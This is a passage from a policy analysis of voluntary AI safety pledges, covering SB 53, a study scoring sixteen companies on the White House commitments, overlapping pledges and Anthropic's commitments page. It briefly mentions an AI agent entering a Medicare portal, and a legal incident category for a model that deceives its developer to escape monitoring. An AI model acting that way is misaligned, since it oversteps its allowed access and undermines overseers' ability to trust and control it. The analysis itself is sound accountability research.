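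The revocation may have prolonged the commitments. Section 4.2 of the order required developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations to report their red-teaming results and their protection of model weights to the federal government. This was the closest thing to a federal regulation on the first and third commitments. If the clause refers to federal regulation, the revocation left no obvious rule that could trigger it. The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't qualify, because it is voluntary.

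The administration that had asked for the commitments left office. No official had been assigned to monitor them, so the change removed political pressure but did not end any formal monitoring role.

### What binding law adds to a framework

SB 53 resembles the Seoul commitments more than the White House list, but it adds much of what the Seoul text lacks. In its findings, the California legislature acknowledged that major developers already published frameworks voluntarily but concluded that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public.

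| Question | Seoul commitments | SB 53, for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks? | Nobody | A state office receives incident reports; the attorney general can seek penalties |
| What is due? | One framework, by February 2025 | A report with each new model; a yearly review of the framework; risk summaries on internal use, normally every three months |
| How can a framework change? | The company publishes its reasons, with no time limit | The company publishes the new version and its justification within 30 days |
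| What if a company breaks its framework? | No consequence in the text | It breaks the law |

The last row shows the largest change. A company still writes its own framework, but it must comply with it and must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. Good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time are exempt.

However, SB 53 omits the strongest Seoul promise. Developers must describe how they review risks and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, but the law does not forbid deployment above a threshold. Companies have a reason to leave such a ban out of their frameworks, because including it would make it enforceable.

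Anthropic publishes a framework for SB 53 and separately keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a "voluntary safety policy", which may go beyond the law or differ from it. This lets the company promise more in the voluntary policy without a legal duty to comply with it. Its statements about that policy still carry some legal risk, because SB 53 also prohibits misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

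SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. But the OpenAI agent's entry into the Medicare portal would probably not have qualified. Three of the law's four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Even if the incident had qualified, the report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, which has no duty to tell Australia. The public would see little of it, since incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the office will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027.

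## Scoring company conduct against the pledges

None of the governments behind the four pledges checked whether companies kept them, so researchers and journalists have tried to. Wang and colleagues made the most extensive attempt, scoring all sixteen companies that accepted the White House commitments. They published their results in October 2025 in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society.

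### From eight commitments to 480 scores

The four researchers took 30 short passages from the commitments and turned each into an indicator. The clause on model weights became three indicators: whether the company has security controls for its weights, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and gives access to the weights only to staff who need it. General good practice in cloud security doesn't count towards the first.

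A company scores 1 on an indicator if its own published documents show that it did what the passage asks, and 0 otherwise. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports, outside analyses and anything published after 31 December 2024. They collected model reports, policies and blog posts, then used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look for documents they had missed. Two of them separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each. All four then settled the disagreements.

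The totals below add up the scores for each indicator, which Wang and colleagues list in a longer version of the paper.

| White House commitment | Indicators | Points awarded | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 3 | 17 of 48 | 35% |
| 2. Information sharing | 4 | 34 of 64 | 53% |
| 3. Protecting model weights | 3 | 11 of 48 | 23% |
| 4. Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 11 of 32 | 34% |
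| 5. Labelling AI content | 4 | 59 of 64 | 92% |
| 6. Public reports on models | 7 | 72 of 112 | 64% |
| 7. Research on societal risks | 4 | 35 of 64 | 55% |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 17 of 48 | 35% |
| All | 30 | 256 of 480 | 53% |

The commitment on public reporting has seven indicators and the one on rewards for reporting flaws has two, so the first counts for three and a half times as much. Weighting the eight commitments equally would lower the overall average to 49% and put Microsoft above Google.

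All sixteen companies described what their models can do, which the researchers attributed to market forces. None earned the point for helping citizens understand AI. OpenAI had launched a $2 million education fund with Microsoft, but the researchers judged that it covered what AI can do but not its nature, limitations or impact. They read some other clauses more loosely. Amazon earned no point for helping firms that use AI for drug development and energy savings, because those services are commercial, but Palantir earned the same point for a partnership with an energy company that also looks commercial.

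### Who scored well

OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of 30 indicators), and Apple lowest, at 13%. Apple had joined five months before the cut-off, while the other fifteen companies had joined at least fifteen months before it.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. These comparisons largely overlap, because the July group consists of the six Forum members and Inflection. Inflection, the only early signer outside the Forum, scored 37%, below the September average. This suggests that signing early does not explain the higher scores, but one company is weak evidence, especially one that had lost much of its staff to Microsoft.

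Forum membership also earned points directly. Wang and colleagues gave all six members a point for sharing information with other companies and another for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. But the Forum's members signed their agreement on sharing threats only in March 2025, after the cut-off. They may have shared information informally before then, though the scores don't depend on any evidence that they did. Without these two indicators, members average 73% and the rest 42%, so the gap narrows only from 34 percentage points to about 31.

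Most of the gap therefore has another cause. The researchers suggest the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments. The Forum's members are also large or well-funded developers with staff to write long model reports, which raises their scores under a method that relies on published documents.

### Points for models a company doesn't make

The 92% for labelling is the most misleading figure in the study. Eight companies had flagship models that produced neither images nor audio, so the researchers automatically passed them on all four labelling indicators. Amazon's flagship model produced images but not audio, so it received one automatic pass. These automatic passes account for 33 of the 59 points awarded for labelling.

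Without those passes, companies earned 26 of 31 points, or 84%. That is still the highest score for any commitment, so the researchers' finding that companies did best on labelling holds. The automatic passes distort the company totals more, because four of them add 13 percentage points to a company's score. The last column below counts only the indicators that applied to each company.

| Company | Published score | Automatic passes | Score without them |
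|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 0 | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 4 | 77% |
| Google | 77% | 0 | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 0 | 73% |
| Meta | 67% | 0 | 67% |
| Amazon | 67% | 1 | 66% |
| IBM | 53% | 4 | 46% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 4 | 42% |
| Salesforce | 50% | 4 | 42% |
| Cohere | 43% | 4 | 35% |
| Adobe | 37% | 0 | 37% |
| Stability | 37% | 0 | 37% |
| Palantir | 37% | 4 | 30% |
| Inflection | 37% | 4 | 27% |
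| Scale AI | 37% | 4 | 27% |
| Apple | 13% | 0 | 13% |

Adobe and Inflection tie in the published ranking. Adobe earned its labelling points by helping to build the industry's system for recording where content comes from, while Inflection got the same points because its chatbot doesn't generate images. If only the indicators that apply to each company are counted, Adobe is ten points ahead and the average for all sixteen companies falls to about 49%.

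Versions of the paper are inconsistent about Palantir's score on weight security. The longer version gives the company an automatic pass on all three indicators because, as far as the researchers know, it isn't a frontier developer. The average for that commitment is 11 of 48, or 23%, with those passes and 8 of 48, or 17%, without them. The published paper gives 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. It also lists Palantir among eleven companies that scored nothing on weight security, which agrees only with the lower figure. Leaving Palantir out altogether gives 8 of 45, or 18%, so 17% is the better figure to quote.

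The published company scores don't match the published average either. They add up to 252 points, or 52.5%. The paper's average of 53.3% requires 256 points, which is the total if Palantir scores 47% and Scale AI 40%, as they do in the longer version's table. The published abstract gives the average as 54%, while the abstract by Wang and colleagues on the conference's website still gives 52%. These differences don't affect the broad result, but anyone citing the study should say which version a number comes from.

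### What a zero means, and what a one means

A zero means the researchers didn't find sufficient public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Salesforce scored 0 for internal red-teaming despite having run 19 exercises, because it hadn't disclosed whether they covered misuse, societal risks and national security. IBM and Nvidia sell security services that detect insider threats, but both scored 0 in that category because neither clearly stated that it protects its own models this way.

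The sixth commitment, which accounts for seven of the 30 indicators, was the only one in which companies promised to publish information. A zero on one of those seven is reasonable evidence of a broken promise, provided the model was in scope. On the other 23, a company could have kept its promises and still scored zero because it didn't disclose what it had done. This matters most for weight security, where a careful company has good reason not to describe its defences. Wang and colleagues accept this, but they point out that each of the three weight-security indicators was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

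A score of 1 has the opposite weakness, because it relies on the company's own account. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first companies signed, repeated a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into a single week. A whistleblower told the *Post* that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI's point for internal red-teaming is based on its report on a later model, o1, and the rule against using press reports would have excluded the story anyway.

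The scoring also treated the two options in the fourth commitment as separate indicators, although the commitment lets companies choose between new rewards and an existing bounty programme. Google, Meta, Amazon and Adobe kept the promise by extending existing programmes but got only half marks. Inflection lost a point for not extending an existing programme, although it had none. Eight of the sixteen companies met at least one of the two indicators, so 50% kept the promise as written, not 34%.

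The indicator for covering every listed risk was also stricter than the September text, which has a "where relevant" exception. The recorded reasons for the scores are uneven. Google lost this point because its tests left out the effects of tool use, but the reason given for Anthropic's pass doesn't mention tool use.

### How far the two scorers agreed

The two scorers gave the same answer on 363 of 480 pairs, or 75.6%, which the researchers call substantial agreement. They didn't report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, but it is possible to estimate it. Assume that each scorer gave a 1 about 53% of the time, as in the final scores. Chance agreement is then 0.53² + 0.47², or about 0.50, and

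$$\kappa \approx \frac{0.756 - 0.502}{1 - 0.502} \approx 0.51$$

This is an estimate, because the paper doesn't report how often each person gave a 1 before the discussion. If both had done so 65% of the time, kappa would be about 0.46. On a widely used scale, values from about 0.4 to 0.6 are "moderate" and only values above 0.6 are "substantial".

The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the commitments' vague wording and on differences in how much detail companies publish. They revised their criteria as disagreements came up.

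The scorers disagreed on 117 company-indicator pairs, about seven for each company. One indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a single decision accounts for the published gap between Anthropic and Google. Reversing seven decisions in the same direction would move a company's score by 23 points, which could reorder the middle of the ranking but couldn't close the 70-point gap between OpenAI and Apple.

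The versions also differ on the top scores. The text of the longer version gives Microsoft 83%, level with OpenAI, but its table gives Microsoft 73%, the same as the published score.

### Other attempts to check the pledges

In the earliest scoring exercise, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2023), whose work Wang and colleagues cite, scored the company safety policies that the UK had collected before Bletchley against the UK's own recommendations. This kind of scoring can expose a gap in a policy, such as a plan to test models with no threshold. It can't show whether a company followed its policy, because it examines only the policy itself.

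In July 2024 *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original White House signatories what they had done about each commitment. All but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä found evidence of progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, and less evidence of it on information sharing, public reports and rewards for reporting flaws. She also asked outside researchers to comment. The survey had no scoring system, and the replies were brief. But companies could use their replies to explain things they had never published, which the later study could not count.

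The Transformer article, from the same summer, drew partly on the work of Zach Stein-Perlman, who assesses AI companies for AI Lab Watch. He thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments, though often weakly. His assessment matches the later study's finding that Microsoft and Meta didn't appear to test whether their models could copy themselves. Meta responded that it tested autonomous cyber abilities, which it considers a possible precursor to self-copying.

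The two assessments disagree about OpenAI's bounty programme. According to Transformer, it excluded problems with the models themselves, although the White House text includes rewards for reporting "unsafe behaviors". Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks because it had expanded the programme to include model issues, citing an OpenAI page. OpenAI could have changed its rules between the two assessments, but the cited page doesn't show this because it dates from 2023, the year before Transformer's article. Stein-Perlman also objected that the Google, Microsoft and Meta programmes excluded jailbreaks. A yes-or-no indicator can't record such exclusions, because a programme that pays for only some flaws gets the same point as one that pays for all of them.

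The Brennan Center's 2025 review of the Munich elections accord covered 27 signatories and eight commitments, and it drew partly on letters from the companies. Such letters help show which tools exist, such as Amazon's and Google's watermarks. They are much weaker evidence of how platforms dealt with deceptive content, because a platform can describe its policy without disclosing how often it acted on it. The accord had also expired by then, so companies could no longer improve their compliance with it.

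The Seoul commitments are simpler to track because their main promise was to publish a safety framework by a set date. According to METR's index, fourteen of the twenty signatories had published one by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Two readers of that index would hardly ever disagree about whether a framework exists, whereas Wang's scorers disagreed on a quarter of their decisions.

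The 70% measures publication only. METR's comparison of twelve frameworks also records which subjects each one covers, and the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index includes whether companies have independent audits. None of them can establish from outside whether a company followed its framework on a particular model. A company that publishes a weak framework and follows it would look the same in METR's comparison as one that publishes a strong framework and ignores it.

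### What companies would have done anyway

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a pledge had changed what a company did. Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024), a summary of the *MIT Technology Review* article, notes that it was unclear whether companies would have taken the same steps without the commitments.

Some of the evidence in the scoring study is older than the pledge. The researchers searched the whole of 2023, including the months before any company signed. Meta earned two points from sources dated 2022, one for a climate partnership and one for a course on AI. Salesforce's point for protecting children cites a page from 2019. Counting this work was fair because the companies promised to support such work rather than start it, but it can't be an effect of a promise made in 2023.

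Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify what they changed because of it. That would help, though companies have an interest in crediting their pledges for changes.

Researchers could also score companies before and after a pledge and compare them with similar companies that hadn't made it. Suppose, with invented figures, that signatories rose from 40% to 60% while the others rose from 30% to 45%. The pledge would then account for about 5 of the signatories' 20 points of improvement. This works only if both groups would have improved equally without the pledge. Governments invited the leading developers, which may have been improving faster anyway, so the method could overstate the pledge's effect. It could also understate the effect if companies outside the pledge copied those inside it. Few companies would suit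 the comparison group. xAI and Mistral never accepted the White House commitments, but both took part at Bletchley within four months of the first announcement.

The Seoul deadline is a slightly better test. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the summit, so the pledge can't have produced them. The other eleven companies published theirs later, most of them probably with the deadline in mind. But the EU's rules for the most capable models were due to apply six months after the deadline, and a company preparing to comply would have needed to write down much of the same material.

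## Whether overlapping pledges strengthened or diluted accountability

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in all four core instruments, so each has had to answer for several sets of similar promises at once. Each new text added promises that outsiders could hold these companies to and that the companies could use to measure themselves.

Whether overlapping pledges made companies more accountable depends on what accountability requires. In a widely used 2007 definition, the political scientist Mark Bovens describes it as a relationship in which an actor must explain itself to a forum, which can be any person or body. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens counts informal consequences such as bad publicity, so a newspaper or campaign group can act as a forum in a weak sense.

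Such a forum can't make anyone reply. On 18 December 2024 the Brennan Center (2025) asked Amazon for a statement on its White House and Munich pledges by 16 January. An Amazon employee later replied that staff absences had delayed the information. Amazon eventually answered, but it could have ignored the request without breaking either pledge.

### Anthropic under four pledges

Anthropic is the best company to test because it took part in all four instruments and publishes a page matching its practices to its pledges. The table applies each part of Bovens' definition of accountability to Anthropic.

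| Part | White House commitments | Hiroshima code | Bletchley testing pledge | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | None named | The OECD, for companies that choose to report | Governments, which accept a role in seeing that outside tests happen | None named |
| Duty to explain | A public report on each covered model | Answers to a questionnaire | None | A safety framework, and openness about how the company carries it out |
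| Questioning | None | Fixed questions, with no check on whether answers are true | None, except under separate testing agreements | None |
| Consequences | None | Removal from the OECD's list of participants | None | None |

The OECD comes closest to being a full forum, though a weak one. The four pledges also can't fill the gaps in one another. The OECD may remove a company for not doing what it told the OECD, but it can't judge whether the company kept its Seoul promises.

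Anthropic, for example, dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026. It explained why, as the Seoul text requires when a company changes its approach. Semafor reported that a board member defended the change as a way to avoid "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The questioning came from outsiders such as the Center for AI Safety, whose *AI Safety Newsletter #69* argued that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all lacked robust commitments against releasing models they considered highly dangerous. Such bad publicity is a consequence in Bovens' sense. But the governments that brokered the Seoul commitments had kept no role in judging breaches, so nobody with official standing had to decide whether Anthropic had broken them.

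### Why several pledges might help

When several pledges include the same practice, people can come to expect it. Twenty companies promised at Seoul to protect unreleased model weights, so a developer that refused would now have to explain why it differed from all of them. The drafters copied from one another, but that doesn't weaken this argument, because an expectation can spread by copying.

Similar texts can also make commitments cheaper to meet. Habuka and Socol de la Osa argue that compatible rules across the G7 spare companies the cost of complying twice. They accept that soft law cannot ensure compliance, and want the G7 to add a shared vocabulary and a way for people harmed by AI to seek redress. Once a practice is familiar, lawmakers can make it compulsory with less resistance. The phrase "unreleased model weights", which appeared in the White House list, is now in California's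 Senate Bill 53.

Later pledges also filled gaps in earlier ones. The Seoul commitments asked companies to set risk thresholds, which no earlier instrument had done, and brought in ten companies that had never accepted the White House commitments.

The last argument for overlapping pledges is that if a government loses interest in its own pledge, companies remain bound by the others. The table uses the obligation scale to show what Anthropic would still be obliged to do if the White House commitments disappeared.

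| White House promise | Grade there | Best grade elsewhere | What would go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect unreleased weights | 3 | 3, Seoul | Access limited by job; a programme to detect insider threats |
| Reward people who report flaws | 3 | 3, Seoul | The requirement of a bounty, contest or prize |
| Mark AI-generated audio and pictures | 3 | 3, Seoul | The tool for checking a file |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 3 | 2, Hiroshima | The promise itself |
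| Test covered models for bias | 3 | 2, Hiroshima | The promise itself |

The insurance pays out, but not in full. Three of the five promises survive with less detail, and the other two become advice.

The overlapping AI pledges resemble what Kal Raustiala and David Victor, writing about plant genetic resources in 2004, called a "regime complex", a set of partly overlapping institutions with no hierarchy among them. In 2011 Victor and Robert Keohane argued that on climate change such a set could work better than a single comprehensive treaty, because it adapts more easily when countries' interests differ and knowledge changes. Both conditions also hold for AI. But the climate institutions included treaties with regular meetings and permanent staff, whereas only one of the four AI pledges led to any regular reporting. The benefits of a regime complex may not carry over to the AI pledges, most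 of which have no institution behind them.

### Why they might hurt

Overlapping pledges can't formally reduce a company's obligations, because making a looser promise doesn't cancel a stricter one. A company that accepted both the White House and the Seoul wording on rewards must still offer a bounty, contest or prize. But overlap weakens accountability when outsiders accept the looser promise as the standard.

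Companies can also get credit several times for the same conduct. Suppose a company already has eight good practices and accepts four pledges that each ask for those eight. It can truthfully report that it has kept 32 promises without changing anything. Similarly, Anthropic and OpenAI made the Seoul promise on safety frameworks the year after they published theirs.

Overlapping pledges let AI companies choose which text to cite. Trade lawyers call a related problem forum shopping, in which a government that can take the same dispute to either the World Trade Organization or a regional tribunal may pick the one more likely to rule in its favour. No tribunal hears complaints about the AI pledges, so companies can choose only the text, and that choice is harder to spot because nobody has to file anything.

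Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs argued in 2007 that the fragmentation of international law favours powerful states, partly because weaker ones struggle to organise across so many bodies. The same probably applies to companies and their critics. Google can afford staff to follow four processes, while a small watchdog group may manage only one. Wide membership can also make a pledge's wording vaguer. The Seoul commitments, for example, let each company decide for itself which risks were intolerable.

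There are good replies to the argument that overlapping pledges diluted accountability. In 2020, Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp warned that a single central body for AI governance could be slow and brittle, and that locking in a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation. Much of the evidence for dilution shows only that the pledges were weak. The Center for AI Safety attributes the weakening of companies' commitments to growing profit incentives, which would have been the same under a single voluntary pledge. Overlap is to blame only where a company used one pledge to obscure or excuse its conduct under another.

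### The page that lost a pledge

Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments is one place to look for this. When first published, it covered 72 promises from the previous 16 months, according to MLex's *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*. If those months began in July 2023, the page launched around November 2024.

Anthropic removed the White House commitments from its website in late February or early March 2025, roughly six weeks after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The removed items included promises to share information on risks and to research bias, while the Biden-era promises on image-based sexual abuse remained. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, spotted the removal. Anthropic appeared to have given no notice, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its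 website*.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded that the edit "isn't a change in substance" and that the company was working on a fix. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported on 6 March that he also said the company still followed the White House commitments. By 28 August the 2023 list was back, and Anthropic named it fourth among eight instruments.

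An archived copy from Anthropic, headed 19 November 2024, names the same eight. But it also describes the company's Economic Index, which launched in February 2025, so Anthropic must have edited the text without changing the date. The copy therefore doesn't establish what the page contained that November. It could come from just before the deletion or from the repair.

This episode is the closest any of the pledges came to Bovens' full sequence. An outsider noticed a lapse and complained publicly, a founder explained it within days, and the company restored the list. The White House pledge survived its sponsor's departure, but more because of a watchdog's complaint than because of other pledges. The correction also concerned a list on a website, not what the company was doing to keep its promises.

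### Counting the tags

Anthropic ends most sections of the page with the names of the pledges they relate to. Counting these tags shows how often it credits each pledge. The copy headed November 2024 and the August 2025 version have the same tags, so they share a column.

| Instrument | Tags in the two earlier versions | Tags on 23 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code | 12 | 13 |
| Seoul AI Business Pledge | 10 | 11 |
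| Trusted Tech Alliance | – | 7 |
| Seoul commitments | 5 | 5 |
| New Delhi commitments | – | 2 |
| Four pledges on elections, sexual abuse and extremism | 7 | 7 |
| White House commitments of 2023 | 0 | 0 |

None of the three versions tags any practices to the White House list, so even when Anthropic restored the list, readers couldn't tell which practices were meant to fulfil it. The Hiroshima code has the most tags, though no company signed it. This gives some support to the view that overlapping pledges strengthened accountability. Anthropic's July 2026 update also says that the company adheres to the code, a plainer undertaking than anything in its first report to the OECD. American law prohibits companies from deceiving consumers, so a public claim like this may carry a legal risk that the G7's advice did not.

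Anthropic now more often credits one practice to several pledges. Excluding the sections on elections, abuse and extremism, 8 of 15 tagged sections named more than one pledge in the earlier versions, compared with 13 of 16 by July 2026. In its introduction, Anthropic acknowledges "considerable overlap" between the pledges' core requirements.

Some of Anthropic's tags credit its practices to the least demanding pledges, as one would expect if companies were choosing the easiest text.

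| Practice | Core pledges in which companies promised it | Tags in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying people who report flaws | White House, Seoul | Hiroshima code, Trusted Tech Alliance |
| Two-party controls on access to models | White House and Seoul, as part of protecting weights | Hiroshima code |
| Following work on watermarks | White House and Seoul, as part of labelling | Hiroshima code, Seoul AI Business Pledge |
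| Using AI for health, science and education | White House, Seoul | Hiroshima code, Seoul AI Business Pledge |

Anyone who relied on the tags would think Anthropic runs its bounty programme on the G7's advice, when the company had twice promised to offer rewards. The omission is unlikely to be strategic, because the company gives up credit it could claim. It seems more likely that whoever added the Seoul tags worked from the numbered paragraphs and missed some of the practices in the introduction. Still, if Anthropic closed the programme, the page would suggest that it had stopped following advice rather than broken a promise.

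A change to the section on risk thresholds is more serious. In the earliest copy, Anthropic explained that models past its thresholds would "present intolerable levels of risk" if it kept them under its current safeguards. This matched the Seoul text, in which companies promised to define intolerable risk. By August 2025 Anthropic had removed this explanation and described the thresholds only as corresponding to levels of required safeguards, but the section kept its Seoul tag. Then, in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. On the July page, the company says it updated its policy in February "to reflect our current understanding" but doesn't mention the pledge, and the Seoul tag is still there. The tag therefore shows that a policy and a pledge concern the same subject, but not whether the policy does what the pledge asks.

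The page is organised by Anthropic's practices, with pledges attached to each, so it has no place for a pledge without a matching practice. A list organised by pledge, with the company's evidence beside each one, would show where evidence was missing.

### What the OECD got

Anthropic used the same page to answer the OECD. Of the 39 answers in its April 2025 report, 33 do little more than refer readers to the company's own web pages. Someone who sees overlap as efficient would approve, because the OECD's questions cover the same topics as the other pledges, so there is little point in repeating the answers, and readers have one place to look.

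This works only if the page answers the question. The OECD asked directly whether the company had a programme for detecting insider threats, a safeguard that it had promised in 2023. Anthropic referred readers to a section titled "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards". The archived copy has a section with that title, and it lists six measures:

- security controls;
- outside evaluations;
- threat modelling;
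- research on attacks specific to AI;
- checks on suppliers;
- features for business customers.

None of these is a programme for detecting insiders. Neither are the two-party controls described elsewhere on the page, though they would make theft by an employee harder. The company therefore didn't answer yes or no to a yes-or-no question from the only forum with a set list of questions for companies, and its report still met the OECD's test for completeness.

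The page also keeps changing while the report stays the same. By July 2026 the section's title had changed to "Cybersecurity Safeguards" and no longer included "insider threat". Anthropic keeps archived copies for each half-year, so readers can reconstruct what the company meant at the time, though the misdated copy shows that this isn't always straightforward.

### New Delhi, February 2026

The international summits began as a way for governments to coordinate against threats from advanced AI, as TIME noted when the fourth met in New Delhi. The governments' declaration there emphasises sharing AI's benefits and widening access to it (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). Separately, on 19 February, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced two promises by AI companies, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments.

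ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026) describes the first New Delhi commitment as a pledge to improve understanding of how people use AI, which is meant to inform policy on matters such as jobs. Companies would do this through "anonymised and aggregated insights", according to the minister, quoted by LatestLY. The second commitment is about testing models in more languages and contexts. Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* lists the Indian developers Sarvam and Soket among those that joined. Neither had accepted any of the core pledges.

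Fortune (2026) called the two promises safety commitments, which is generous, since neither concerns thresholds, weights or a decision not to release a model. The second is relevant to safety, though, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in a language its developer tested less.

The first New Delhi promise asked Anthropic for something it already did. The company's Economic Index, which analyses anonymised conversations with its Claude models, began a year before the summit. Anthropic credited the index to two pledges on the August 2025 version of its page and to three on the July 2026 version. The second promise may have prompted a change, because the July page describes multilingual tests, in which native speakers write prompts and judge answers, that the August page didn't mention. Anthropic says that its evaluations "increasingly" work this way but doesn't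 give the number of languages or tests.

The minister called both promises voluntary. Outsiders can partly check the index because Anthropic publishes the data behind it. They can repeat the analysis, but they can't confirm how the company turned private conversations into that data.

### Washington, June to September 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks companies for a month of access to advanced models before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days. The request went beyond the four core instruments, none of which committed companies to giving a government an unreleased model. A month would be long enough for the 12 days of continuous testing in the earlier invented example.

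The White House order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* made it policy to work "collaboratively with the private sector". Anthropic, Google and OpenAI welcomed the order. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, told Fortune (2026) that safety frameworks should develop through democratic institutions, to promote accountability and public trust.

The voluntary framework that supports the order was confidential. On 9 September a coalition asked Trump to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). In Bovens' terms, the government had become a much stronger forum, because officials could examine a model instead of reading a company's account of it. But outsiders couldn't learn what the companies had agreed to or what would follow a bad result, whereas they had been able to read and debate the 2023 commitments.

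Governments can also remove a public record, as Anthropic did. In May 2026, a US government page about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI disappeared days after the Commerce Department announced the agreements. The link later led to CAISI's website, according to ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The reason for the page's removal was unclear, and officials did not immediately respond to questions.

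The White House accord of September 2026 was again a public promise. Companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, an idea similar to the independent testing in the first White House commitment of 2023, though auditors could examine a company's procedures as well as its models. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that ignored the outsiders' findings would face no legal penalty.

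The accord also repeated, in looser words, a promise Anthropic and OpenAI had made earlier that month to give evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI attributed its use of its first four assessors to the accord, not to the earlier promise. The assessors' limited access plausibly satisfies the accord's pledge to "work with" evaluators, but it falls short of what OpenAI had already promised.
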